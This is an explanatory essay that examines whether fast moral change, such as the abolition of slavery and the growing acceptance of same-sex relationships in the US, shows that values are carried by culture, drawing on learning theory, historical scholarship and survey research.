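# Rapid Historical Moral Change as Evidence That Values Are Carried by Culture

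## What would it mean for culture to carry human values?

Moral values, the things people care about and judge one another by, differ across history as well as between places. Within a few generations, many societies abolished slavery, stopped court-ordered torture of suspects, and came to accept same-sex couples. People often infer from the speed of these changes that humans learn much of what they value from one another rather than inheriting it in their genes. Whether this inference holds depends on what else could have produced changes that fast.

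In September 1906 the Bronx Zoo in New York displayed Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo aged about 23, in its Monkey House with an orangutan. The exhibit had the support of respectable people. William Hornaday, the zoo's director, thought it a valuable spectacle, and Madison Grant, secretary of the society that ran the zoo, backed him. The *New York Times* claimed in an editorial not to understand the objections, arguing that pygmies stood "very low in the human scale" and that Benga would not benefit from school. In July 2020, about four generations later, the society apologised. In *Understanding Our History*, its president condemned the episode as "unconscionable racial intolerance" (Samper, 2020).

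Plenty of people objected in 1906 too. Samper recounts that Black ministers in the city protested at once and brought the exhibit to an end within days. The difference today is that more people object, and they include the people who run zoos and newspapers.

### Values, drives and what produces them

A value is a lasting disposition to care about something, to judge by it and to act on it. People hold terminal values for their own sake, and instrumental values because they believe these lead to something else they value. According to The Independent, the future prime minister George Canning defended bull-baiting with dogs in 1800 by saying that it inspired courage. If he meant this, he valued courage, and valued bull-baiting as a way of getting it.

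An innate drive is a motive or reward signal that develops in nearly everyone without teaching, such as hunger, care for kin or the desire for approval. Cultural transmission is the passing of norms, beliefs and values from person to person by learning. A person's value generator is the combination of innate drives, learning, surroundings and inherited culture that produces their values.

"Culture" is harder to define. Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, settle for a minimal definition in which culture consists of beliefs, practices or representations that are widespread in one population, different from those in others, and fairly stable over time. They avoid defining culture as whatever people learn socially, because that would include things like knowing where your partner keeps the cheese. It would also exclude some cultural differences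 that people don't learn from each other. For example, people in Japan sit lower than Europeans because their chairs are lower, not because they learned to from other sitters.

Culture carries a value in the full sense only if a child would not have acquired it without learning it from people who already held it, or from something they left behind, such as a book. Suppose two newborn babies were exchanged, one from the New York of 1906 and one from the New York of 2020. If each grew up with the values of the people around it, the babies' genes would not explain the difference in values between the two periods. But the babies would also grow up with different incomes, medicine, schools and laws, and any of these might have shaped what they came to care about.

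### How a learner comes to care about something new

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes the psychology in terms borrowed from computer science. A person deciding what to do draws on two kinds of knowledge. The transition function covers what leads to what, for example that opening the fridge will probably produce a chocolate bar. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome, say 0 for the fridge and 10 for the chocolate. An outcome with a nonzero number is an end, which the person seeks or avoids for its own sake. A mere means scores zero, however useful it is. Terminal values therefore belong to the reward function, while learning a new instrumental value is only learning something about how the world works.

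Evolution sets part of the reward function: food, water, sex, pain and, on Rigoli's reading of studies of very young children, company and cooperation. Can anything be added later?

When a neutral thing regularly comes before a reward, it can become rewarding itself, a process psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. The best evidence for this comes from rats. In an experiment that Rigoli describes, Parkinson and colleagues repeatedly showed rats a visual cue and then gave them sugar water. Next they gave the rats sugar water along with lithium chloride, which made them sick and spoiled the sugar's appeal. Finally they offered a lever that produced the cue but no sugar. The rats still pressed it, which they would have had no reason to do if they had wanted the cue only as a sign of sugar.

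A second process needs no reward for the learner. Greer and Singer-Dudek gave children aged three to five a plastic disc for each correct answer in a task, and the discs made no difference to how well they did. The children then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to get them. After that, discs improved their performance. Rigoli considers this the clearest case of what he calls imitative incentive learning, in which people infer what others want and come to want it themselves. This is thin evidence for a theory of morals. Few studies isolate the effect, and a sceptic could say that the children never cared about the discs and wanted only to be like their peers, which is an innate social motive. A related result points the other way, since reading about someone pursuing money made people pursue it harder only if they were already interested in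 money.

*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) places these two processes inside a society, using the example of a French serf in the Middle Ages. The local lord punishes disobedience, the serf's neighbours tell stories of people who suffered for defying authority, and the serf sees other serfs comply. Together, these experiences lead the serf to value obedience to authority for its own sake. The example illustrates the theory but does not test it, since nobody can now check whether serfs obeyed out of conviction or fear.

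The arithmetic is easy to do by hand. Rigoli gives a standard formula, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, for how a neutral thing gains value when a reward follows it:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α × (R(t) − V(t))

V is the value the thing currently has for the learner, R is the innate reward that follows it, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two children have identical innate equipment, so that for both of them adult approval gives a reward of 10 and the learning rate is 0.2. Adults smile at the first child when she obeys her elders and at the second when she speaks her mind. Neither child values either behavior at first. After one smile, obedience is worth 0 + 0.2 × (10 − 0) = 2 to the first child. After two it is worth 2 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 3.6, and after ten about 8.9. After ten smiles, the second child values speaking her mind just as much, and she still places no special value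 on obedience.

Suppose the first child is alone with forbidden sweets, worth 5 to her, and no adult will ever find out whether she eats them. If obedience were only a means to approval, it would bring her nothing here, and she would eat the sweets. Because obedience itself is worth 8.9 to her, she leaves them.

The same rule can also weaken a value. Once the adults stop smiling, R is zero and obedience loses a fifth of its value each time she obeys, falling to 7.1, then 5.7, then 4.6. After the third unrewarded act, she values the sweets more than obedience. Adult morals are much more stable. Rigoli cites a large body of research in which people acquire their ethical values when young and mostly keep them. Something other than reward must maintain these values, and Rigoli and Lennon suggest imitation, since people keep seeing others pursue what was once rewarded long after the reward has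 gone.

A bigger gap in the account is that the experiments concern lights, tones and plastic discs, and no experiment has yet shown that an abstraction such as generosity can become an end in the same way. Rigoli guesses that people generalise, though he calls the idea speculative. Someone whose family approves of her attending services, dressing traditionally and deferring to her parents may infer that these are all ways of "respecting tradition", and pursue that from then on. The learning studies therefore make it plausible that people can acquire new terminal values from those around them, but they don't establish how much of human morality arises that way.

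### The argument from speed

Historical change looks like a way round the limits of the laboratory, because it involves real moral values and whole societies. The argument runs:

1. Within a few generations, many societies changed greatly in what their members valued.
2. Over the same generations, the genes of those societies did not change enough to explain it.
3. So something other than genes carries the part of their values that changed.

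Premise 2 rests on the difference in speed between cultural and genetic change. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* (Stanford, 2019), a review of books by Robert Boyd and Cecilia Heyes, explains that a cultural trait, unlike a gene, can spread or vanish without anyone having to die or reproduce first, because people can change their behaviour within one lifetime.

The conclusion covers only the part of human values that changed. If parents in 1906 and parents in 2020 loved their children equally, the argument gives no reason to think that their love is either cultural or innate, since people can pass on a stable tradition as well as a changing one. The ability to learn values also still depends on genes. Both children in the example needed an inborn liking for approval before anyone's smile could teach them anything.

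The larger difficulty is that a change in values can be non-genetic without being culturally transmitted. Nettle and Heintz describe a community that runs short of food. Because everyone in it has the same evolved machinery for noticing scarcity, they all become warier of waste at about the same time, and customs of lavish display fall out of favour. Attitudes shift across the whole population within years, without any genetic change or anyone copying anyone else. This is an evoked response, a difference in attitudes that arises when people with the same innate psychology face different conditions.

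Rigoli and Lennon's theory is closer to this than its name suggests. In their account, a change in social structure triggers a change in values by altering which acts are rewarded, while imitation mostly slows the change in values. They cite historians who argue that the Black Death, by killing a third of Europe's people, gave the surviving peasants more bargaining power and led them to want freedom. That may be right, but it is equally plausible that peasants had always wanted freedom and could now demand it, in which case only their circumstances changed.

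### Four rivals to cultural transmission

Each of the following could produce something that looks like rapid moral change, and each would leave different traces.

- Genetic change: people with certain heritable dispositions had more children, and their descendants came to outnumber the rest. Average opinion would then move only as the old died and the young replaced them, with few people changing their minds in adulthood. The dispositions in question would have to be strongly heritable, and the differences in family size large. Evidence that many individuals reversed their views within ten or twenty years would count heavily against it.

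- Enforced behaviour: people stopped doing the thing because it became costly, and cared no more about its victims than before. Parliament eventually banned bull-baiting, and a ban can empty the bull-ring without softening a single spectator. The test has the same logic as the one with the rats, which is to take away the payoff and watch. If the old conduct returns when policing lapses, or if people answer differently in private than in public, enforcement was doing the work. Rigoli and Lennon raise the same doubt about someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut, and who may have come to like the haircut or may only want to be liked.

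- Changed factual beliefs: people kept their terminal values and learned something new about the world. The *Times* editorial of 1906 rested partly on a claim of fact, that schooling would be wasted on Benga. A reader who believed that, and later found it false, might condemn the exhibit by the very standards that had once excused it. This explanation gains if moral verdicts flip when people receive new information, and loses if people who agree on all the facts go on disagreeing about what is right. Since people get most of their beliefs from others, culture would still be carrying something important here. It would be carrying beliefs, though, and not ends.

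- An innate psychology responding to new conditions: the evoked response, as in the case of scarcity. If it is the main cause, societies that have had no contact with each other should shift in the same direction when they become richer or safer, and should shift back when they become poor or frightened again.

Cultural transmission makes traits lag behind changes in circumstances. Boyd argues, as Stanford reports it, that if people simply worked out the best response to their present situation, the "shadow of history" would be short, meaning that what their ancestors did would hardly matter. Comparative studies of cultural traits find a long, though finite, shadow, with many traits following a group's history even where present needs favor something else. This is good evidence that people copy, but weaker evidence about rapid moral change, where the shadow turned out to be short. To explain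 such change by transmission, one has to show that new values spread through contact with friends, preachers, books or broadcasts faster than the surrounding conditions can account for.

These explanations can also be true together. Nettle and Heintz hold that every cultural pattern involves both evolved responses and chains of learning. Language is similar, in that the capacity for it is universal but whether a child speaks Mandarin or Swahili depends on the people around them. The question for any particular change is therefore how much each cause contributed.

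### Why AI researchers care

This question also matters in practice to people who want to build AI systems that share human values. If human values come from a short list of drives plus a general ability to learn, it might be fairly simple to reconstruct them by finding the drives, copying the learning rule, and supplying some ordinary experience. If culture supplies much of the content, the drives alone are not enough. The two children in the worked example had the same reward for approval and the same learning rate, but one came to prize obedience and the other came to prize speaking her mind, only because the adults around them smiled at different things. An engineer who copied those two numbers into a machine could not predict from them which child's values it would learn.

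## How did slavery go from accepted to condemned?

Slavery is the biggest example in the argument from speed. Farming societies commonly kept slaves for most of recorded history. The *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, put the enslaved at around 10 to 20 percent of the population in many of these societies, and at about a third in ancient Athens. Ancient law codes regulated slavery without forbidding it. But slavery was never universal. The most egalitarian hunter-gatherer societies have no slaves, so slavery probably became widespread only after people settled to farm.

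Slavery always troubled some people. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that nearly every moral tradition has called slavery "against nature" and then found reasons to allow it. Before the eighteenth century, objectors attacked particular practices, and none organised to end slavery everywhere. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas, for example, challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave Native Americans.

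| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1688 | Settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, write the first known Quaker protest against slavery in the colonies |
| 1776 | Philadelphia's Quakers bar members from owning slaves |
| 1787 | Campaigners in London found a society to abolish the slave trade |
| 1788 | First mass petitions; Parliament limits how many people a slave ship may carry |
| 1791 | The enslaved rise in Saint-Domingue, which becomes independent Haiti in 1804 |
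| 1792 | Second wave of petitions; the Commons votes for gradual abolition, but no law follows |
| 1807 | Britain abolishes its slave trade |
| 1833 | Britain passes its emancipation act; full freedom follows in 1838 |
| 1848 | France abolishes slavery for good, having abolished it in 1794 and restored it in 1802 |
| 1850 | Brazil acts against slave imports |
| 1865 | The United States abolishes slavery after the Civil War |
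| 1888 | Brazil abolishes slavery |
| 1942 | Ethiopia abolishes slavery |
| 1962 | Saudi Arabia and Yemen abolish slavery |
| 1980 | Mauritania abolishes slavery, but makes owning people a crime only in 2007 |

A Briton born in 1760 could have grown up thinking the slave trade was normal, and died at 80 in an empire that had freed its slaves.

### How opposition spread

The Quakers, a Protestant sect whose members had owned slaves since they first reached America, banned slavery among themselves 88 years after the Germantown protest. Brown thinks they did so before other churches because they had no fixed creed, which left more room for dissenters. One dissenter was Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery at first hand in Barbados. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) recounts that Lay then harangued his fellow Quakers with theatrical stunts, and that most of them thought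 him a crank. At first the Quakers wanted only to purify their own society, but around the time of the American Revolution they took the cause to outsiders.

Nine of the twelve founders of the London society of 1787 were Quakers. Thomas Clarkson, its chief organiser, reckoned that nine-tenths of its first 130 or so correspondents around the country were also Quakers, although a modern historian could confirm only 43. In its first year the society printed more than 76,000 pamphlets and reports. Clarkson also drew up a plan of the slave ship *Brooks* that allotted sixteen inches to each person. According to UK Parliament's *The first parliamentary debates*, the committee sent the plan to every member of both Houses. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave who had bought his own freedom, published his autobiography in 1789 and toured Britain to promote it.

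More than a hundred petitions against the slave trade reached Parliament in 1788. Manchester's had 10,639 signatures, which Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* puts at over a fifth of the town's population. In 1792 there were 519 petitions with perhaps 390,000 signatures. The historian Seymour Drescher extrapolated that total from the 44 petitions whose signature counts survive. It may be a little high, since many petitions came from places hardly bigger than villages. Women, who could not sign, could still refuse to buy sugar grown by slaves. Clarkson thought 300,000 people gave it up in 1791 and 1792.

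The geography of the petitions suggests that personal contact mattered. The society's first list of correspondents had one name in Scotland and three in Wales, and both countries sent few petitions in 1788. Before the next campaign, the society sponsored tours of each. In 1792, according to the National Library of Scotland, 185 of the 519 petitions came from Scotland. Living conditions there are very unlikely to have changed enough in four years to explain the increase. It more likely came from people bringing pamphlets and asking for signatures.

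But people who sign when asked may have held the opinion already. Brown's main finding is that many Britons did, and that they were horrified when they learned about the trade but did nothing. He compares them to people today who know that farm animals suffer but still eat meat. If he is right, the campaign mainly taught a great many people who already thought slavery was wrong that they had to act against it. That is still a change in values if a value is a disposition to act as well as to judge, but it is a smaller change than going from approval to horror.

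Enslaved people did not need a new value to oppose slavery. They had always run away and rebelled, and their revolts changed other people's calculations. The rising in Saint-Domingue at first embarrassed the British campaigners, and William Wilberforce, their leader in Parliament, had to postpone his motion. Clarkson replied that only abolishing the trade would keep revolt out of the British islands. After a large rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32, more members of Parliament saw slavery as a danger to the colonies, and those who voted for emancipation for that reason were protecting an interest they already had.

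### Did abolition pay?

Economic interest may explain the whole change. Eric Williams, later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued this in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). In his account, profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's Industrial Revolution. The sugar colonies then declined, and the new industrialists wanted free trade instead of a protected plantation economy. He concluded that Britain gave up slavery once it was no longer profitable, and that moral arguments played little part in the decision.

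Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had killed off a healthy business. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. The decline came after Britain abolished its slave trade. Over the next 35 years, sugar output in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. Most historians now accept that Williams had the timing wrong. Brown said in a 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable.

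Recent work gives more support to another part of Williams's argument, that slavery helped to build British industry. Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, compared parts of Britain whose residents had more or less wealth from slavery. Because slavery might simply have attracted people who were already rich, they used differences in wealth caused by the weather. Bad weather on the Atlantic crossing killed more of the captives, which left some British investors poorer than others for reasons unrelated to their home towns. Places with more slavery wealth ended up with more cotton mills and fewer farm workers. Heblich and colleagues estimate that this wealth raised British income by about as much as a decade of economic growth. These findings don't explain why Parliament abolished slavery. They are compatible both with the view that industry had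 by then got what it needed from slavery, as a follower of Williams could argue, and with a critic's view that Britain gave up something valuable.

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape estimated what Britain gave up between 1808 and 1867. They listed eight kinds of loss, each as an average yearly share of national income.

| Loss to Britain | Percent of national income |
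|---|---|
| The slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for consumers | 0.24 |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |

Kaufmann and Pape give the total as 1.78 percent, but the eight lines add up to 1.95 percent. The difference of 0.17 equals the figure for exports to West Africa. They may have left that line out of the sum because the first line already covers goods supplied to slave traders.

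Government spending on suppression and compensation comes to 0.14 percent, less than a tenth of the total. Most of the rest is business that Britons lost. These losses are hard to measure because they depend on what the same ships, money and workers could earn elsewhere, so the total is best treated as a rough estimate. But even a quarter of it would be nearly twice the 0.23 percent of national income that rich countries gave on average in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died, mostly of disease.

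Some of the public knew what opposing slavery would cost them. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade while saying that they expected to lose exports to Africa. Between 1835 and 1846, British consumers paid at least £5 million a year extra to protect sugar grown by free workers, until Parliament equalised the duties on slave-grown sugar. Brown is less impressed by the popular support. He points out that signing a petition in Nottingham cost the signer almost nothing, since most of the consequences fell overseas. These views can both be right, because the national bill was high, but most households paid it a little at a time in the price of sugar, and the slave owners, who stood to lose most, received £20 million in compensation.

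Material interest therefore explains British policy as a whole poorly, but it doesn't follow that sympathy for Africans explains it. Kaufmann and Pape trace the campaign's core support to Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as one of several national sins for which God would punish England. Someone who opposed slavery only to avert that punishment held an instrumental value that depended on a belief about God. The Dissenters' three largest churches had only about 3.5 percent of English adults in 1807, but the Dissenters won because British politics was so evenly balanced that other parties needed them. The ruling Tories saw abolition in 1807 as a way to repair their reputation, and the Whigs were indebted to the Dissenters for their victory in 1832.

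### Could it have gone otherwise?

Abolition depended so much on a lucky coalition, which suggests that it might not have happened. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown traces the British movement to the American Revolution. While the empire was united, almost everyone with power benefited from keeping quiet about slavery. The war split them, and each side began to blame the other for slavery. After losing the colonies, Britons were unusually open to proposals to reform what remained of the empire, and several groups found abolition useful. Evangelicals, for example, hoped it would help make piety fashionable. Brown thinks slavery would not have become a political issue in the same way without the war.

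MacAskill goes further and suggests that slavery could be legal and widespread today had history gone differently. Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown attributes the accident mainly to the historical moment, while MacAskill attributes it to activists' choices. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the nineteenth-century changes were "actually very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that abolition was not inevitable and that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. He says the unlikely part was that an antislavery movement appeared at all. Once one existed, he thinks, some law against the slave trade or slavery became far more probable.

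There are several objections to this. The historian David Eltis holds that the broad spread of liberal thought in north-western Europe made abolition very likely, because people who claimed equal rights for themselves would find slavery harder and harder to defend. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Williams's emphasis on free-market ideology outlasted his claim about falling profits. The first mass movement against slavery also appeared in the first country to industrialise, at about the same time, which may not be a coincidence. Brown admits that historians have not settled what connects the two. But he flatly rejects the idea that people turn against slavery as they grow richer and better educated, since imperial Rome and the wealthiest states of eighteenth-century Europe were all heavily involved in it. Those cases show that wealth isn't enough, but they are weaker evidence about wealth combined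 with factories, mass schooling and a wider vote.

Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill's account focuses too much on moralists. It celebrates Lay but passes over Abraham Lincoln and Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Saint-Domingue. Armies ended slavery in Haiti and the American South. Haiti's case also counts against Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure, because Haiti did so before Britain had abolished even its slave trade.

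There are few independent cases that could settle the question. Jacques Pierre Brissot, who founded the French abolition society, got the idea on a visit to London, so France is hardly an independent case. Eltis's view would be much stronger if several countries without such contacts had developed their own abolition movements.

The claim that culture carries values gets the most support if Brown and MacAskill are right. On their view, people with the same innate psychology and much the same economy could have gone on tolerating slavery if certain ideas and organisations had not happened to spread. If Eltis is right, abolition was likely but still cultural, because people learn liberal principles from other people. Abolition would be an evoked response only if industrial life itself turned people against slavery, without anyone persuading them. That account fits poorly with how quickly Scotland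 took up petitioning after a lecture tour.

However, Brown's evidence supports the cultural claim less than it first appears to. He argues that the movement was an accident, but also that unease about slavery was old and very widespread. A political accident may have turned unease that many people already shared into a campaign. The history of that campaign cannot explain where the unease came from.

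### Law, opinion and conviction

"Slavery became unacceptable" can mean that the law changed, that most people said they opposed it, or that individuals privately came to care. These often happened at different times, or one happened without the others.

In Britain, opinion changed before the law did. Parliament took 15 years after the great petitions of 1792 to abolish the slave trade, and Royal Museums Greenwich notes that British ships carried nearly 400,000 Africans to the Americas between 1791 and 1800, while the campaign was under way. Elsewhere the law sometimes changed first, under British pressure. The British navy captured some 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 people, but Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) judges that the patrols had at best modest success in reducing the trade. Brazil's law of 1850 reduced it far more, but Brazil passed that law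 after Britain used force against it in a short war. A law made under those conditions is poor evidence of what Brazilians valued, and slavery itself remained legal there for another 38 years. Condemnation did spread between governments, although governments can sign treaties for reasons other than moral conviction. *In the Cause of Humanity*, a 2021 history of humanitarian intervention, describes a growing international consensus from the mid-1840s that slavery was a crime against humanity.

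Private conviction is the hardest of the three to observe, but the evidence historians have shows that it was often narrower than the word "abolitionist" suggests. Brown finds that almost every European opponent of slavery still believed Africans were inferior in some way. They expected freed people to keep working much as before and seldom asked those people what they wanted. Slavery was already illegal in New York when the Bronx Zoo put Ota Benga on display in 1906.

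Forced labour also continued after laws were passed against slavery. Britain's act of 1833 turned most of the people it freed into unpaid "apprentices" of their former owners until 1838. The American amendment of 1865 made an exception for the punishment of crime. In 1901 Mississippi began buying land for Parchman Farm, a prison where segregated convicts picked cotton for the state's profit under threat of the whip. Its worst practices ended only in the 1970s, under pressure from the courts. Germany and the Soviet Union each forced millions of people to work in the 1940s. What We Owe The Future gives a figure of 40.3 million people in forced labour or forced marriage, about 0.5 percent of the world's population, and a later estimate for 2021 is close to 50 million. One historian estimates that more than three-quarters of everyone alive at the end of the eighteenth century was in some form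 of bondage, but that figure includes serfs, so it is not strictly comparable.

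## How fast have attitudes to sexuality and outsiders changed?

Researchers can track recent changes in opinion by asking people the same question years apart, whereas historians of abolition have to infer private opinion from petitions, pamphlets and votes. Since 1973, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, have asked whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all.

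In the US General Social Survey, 11.8 percent of respondents in 1973 said sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all". The figure was 13.6 percent in 1990 and 58.3 percent in 2018, as Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) report in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*. Unweighted counts from the survey's *homosex* table give about 62 percent in 2021 and 61 percent in 2022, so the rise may have stopped.

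In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) compared 483 attitudes that the survey had followed for at least ten years. The median attitude moved by 5.4 percentage points between its first and last readings. Support for same-sex marriage changed the most, rising by more than 47 points, from 11.6 percent in 1988 to 59.2 percent in 2016. Americans went on condemning adultery throughout, so this change was not part of a general relaxing of sexual morals.

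The change also began abruptly. In 1991, 77 percent of Americans called gay sex "always wrong", slightly more than in 1980, but by 1993 the figure had fallen to 66 percent. Rosenfeld finds that people of all ages changed their views at about the same time. He links this to Bill Clinton's promises of gay rights in his 1992 presidential campaign and to the growing number of gay people who came out to friends and family. The timing fits this explanation, but many other things also happened in 1992.

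The polling company Gallup has asked about legal recognition of same-sex marriage since 1996. Support rose from 27 percent that year to 42 percent in 2004 and 71 percent in 2022 and 2023, according to Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling*. By May 2026 it had fallen to 65 percent, mostly because of a drop among Republicans. Their support fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent, while support among independents fell six points to 67 percent and support among Democrats stayed at 87 percent, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Republican support was still well above its 2004 level of 22 percent (Lotz 2026, *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*).

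Gallup's poll of 1,001 adults had a margin of error of four points, according to Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*. If the earlier poll had the same margin, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 5.7 points, so the overall fall of six points is only just outside that range. But PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) also found a decline. Support for laws against discrimination fell from 80 percent in 2022 to 68 percent, and it fell almost as much among independents as among Republicans.

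Republicans and Democrats live in the same country and economy, so a change in general living conditions can't easily explain why Republicans' views reversed while Democrats' views stayed the same. A better explanation is that the two parties' supporters heard different messages. Gallup interviews a new sample every year, so some of the fall may instead come from people joining or leaving the Republican Party.

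### Did people change their minds, or did new people replace them?

Average opinion can change in two ways. In cohort replacement, older people die and younger people with different views take their place. In intracohort change, people born in the same years change their views. The difference matters here because genetic change can move average opinion only through cohort replacement.

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh devised a simple way to estimate the two parts, called linear decomposition. The first step is to score each respondent 1 for "not wrong at all" and 0 for any other answer. The next is to fit an equation to all the respondents from all the surveys:

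acceptance = constant + a × (survey year) + b × (birth year)

Here *a* is the yearly rise in acceptance among people born in the same year, and *b* is the extra acceptance, within any one survey, of people born a year later. Then:

intracohort change = a × (years between the first and last surveys)

cohort replacement = b × (rise in the average birth year of respondents)

For 1973 to 2018, Kranjac and Wagmiller estimate *a* at 0.0060, or 0.6 percentage points a year, which adds up to 27 points over 45 years. They estimate *b* at 0.0042, or 0.42 points per birth year. Their result implies that the average birth year rose by about 41 years, which adds just over 17 points. They repeated the calculation for three shorter periods.

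| Period | Observed change (points) | Intracohort change | Cohort replacement | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | 27.2 | 17.4 | 44.6 |
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 14.5 |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 | 8.2 | 29.2 |

The two parts need not add up to the observed change. The observed change is the difference between only the first and last surveys, while the equation fits straight lines to all the surveys, even though opinion changed faster in some years than in others.

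Even if genes explained all of the change due to cohort replacement, they would account for only 17 of the 47 points. There is no reason to think they explain much of it, since people born in 1990 also grew up with different schools, television and neighbours from people born in 1930. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in the population's education, religious attendance, politics and similar characteristics, their estimate of the change due to cohort replacement over the whole period fell by 46 percent, while their estimate of the change within cohorts hardly moved.

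The reversal in attitudes is even harder to explain genetically. Americans born in the same years became less accepting between 1973 and 1991 and more accepting after that, with the change speeding up after 2002. Many of the same people must have lived through both the fall and the rise with the same genes.

The method has two weaknesses. It can't separate the effects of growing older from those of living through a particular period, because a cohort goes through both at once. It also relies on different people's answers each time. The people born in 1950 who answered in 2018 were not the ones who answered in 1973, and the cohort had also changed through deaths and immigration. To be sure that individuals changed their minds, researchers have to survey the same people again.

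### The same people, eight years on

In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) compared the answers that the same 1,378 Americans gave in surveys in 2008, 2014 and 2016. Each time, respondents chose between full marriage rights, civil unions only, and no legal recognition. Between one survey and the next, 16 to 29 percent changed their answer, mostly towards more support. Men and women, rich and poor, and Southerners and others all moved by similar amounts.

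Lee and Mutz compared each person only with their earlier self, which controls for fixed traits, including genes. Learning that a friend or relative was gay raised the probability of supporting full marriage rights by over 20 percentage points. People also became more supportive when they went to church less often, stopped calling themselves born-again Christians, or gained more education. Living in a state that had recently legalised same-sex marriage had no detectable effect, which counts against the idea that people simply adjusted their opinions to the law.

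Meeting gay people had the largest effect, but the direction of cause is uncertain, because someone who has already become more tolerant is more likely to have a friend come out to them. Lee and Mutz tried to allow for this with a second statistical model and still found an effect of contact. But changing your views through contact is different from copying other people's values. A father who supports same-sex marriage after learning that his son is gay may be acting on a love he already had.

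The factors that Lee and Mutz measured explain only about 4 of the 13 points by which support for full marriage rights rose. The rest was a general drift across the whole panel. Lee and Mutz object that "culture" is an unsatisfying explanation for this drift because the word doesn't pick out any particular cause. Their objection also applies to the argument from speed, because the speed of the change rules out genes but doesn't show what spread or from whom.

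### Most opinions settle early

Changes of mind on this scale are unusual. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 questions that the General Social Survey asked the same people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They wanted to distinguish lasting changes from passing moods and careless answers. If people have settled opinions, someone who gives a different answer the second time is as likely as not to return to the first answer the third time. If people have changed their minds, they should give the new answer again.

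One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If opinions were settled, about 129 of them should have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The 18 extra people, less than 1 percent of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change.

Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change in 75 of the 183 questions, and no question on which more than 5 percent of people changed for good. They conclude that most opinions form by early adulthood and that societies usually change as new generations grow up. All six questions about gay rights were exceptions, which they attribute to the issue's prominence in those years. Later work has broadly supported them. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which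 covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, reports that individuals often change, but usually not by much.

Their method counts no change when everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, because the equation treats that movement as part of the background. It could therefore miss the kind of society-wide drift that Lee and Mutz found.

The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* describes a slower change in attitudes to communist books. In 1972, 42 percent of Americans wanted them removed from public libraries. By 2019 about a quarter did, though opinion within each generation had hardly moved. The fall of about 17 points therefore came from younger generations replacing older ones, which contributed almost exactly as much to the acceptance of same-sex relations. The rest of the change on same-sex relations came from people changing their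 minds.

An opinion that settles early need not be innate, since children may have learned it from the people around them. But these findings do weaken the argument from the speed of change. The shift in attitudes to same-sex relations is the strongest evidence that adults can revise a moral judgment, and people cite it so often because it is an exception.

### Has the moral circle grown?

Many people see the acceptance of gay couples as part of a longer trend. In his *History of European Morals* (1869), the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky described sympathy as spreading from the family to a class, a nation, a group of nations, all of humanity and finally animals. The beings whose interests a person or society considers morally important are now often called the moral circle.

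The philosopher Peter Singer took up Lecky's image in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) and offered an explanation. Evolution gave people concern for their relatives and for those who return favours. But people who live in groups also have to justify what they do to one another, and "it is good for me" convinces nobody else. They therefore look for reasons that anyone in the group could accept, which means giving other members' interests the same weight as their own. Once they reason like this, they find it hard to say why the interests of people outside the group should count for less. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may end up further along than they intended. On this account, the ability to reason, which everyone shares, drives the change, and culture passes on the arguments. If Singer is right, societies should mostly move in the same direction.

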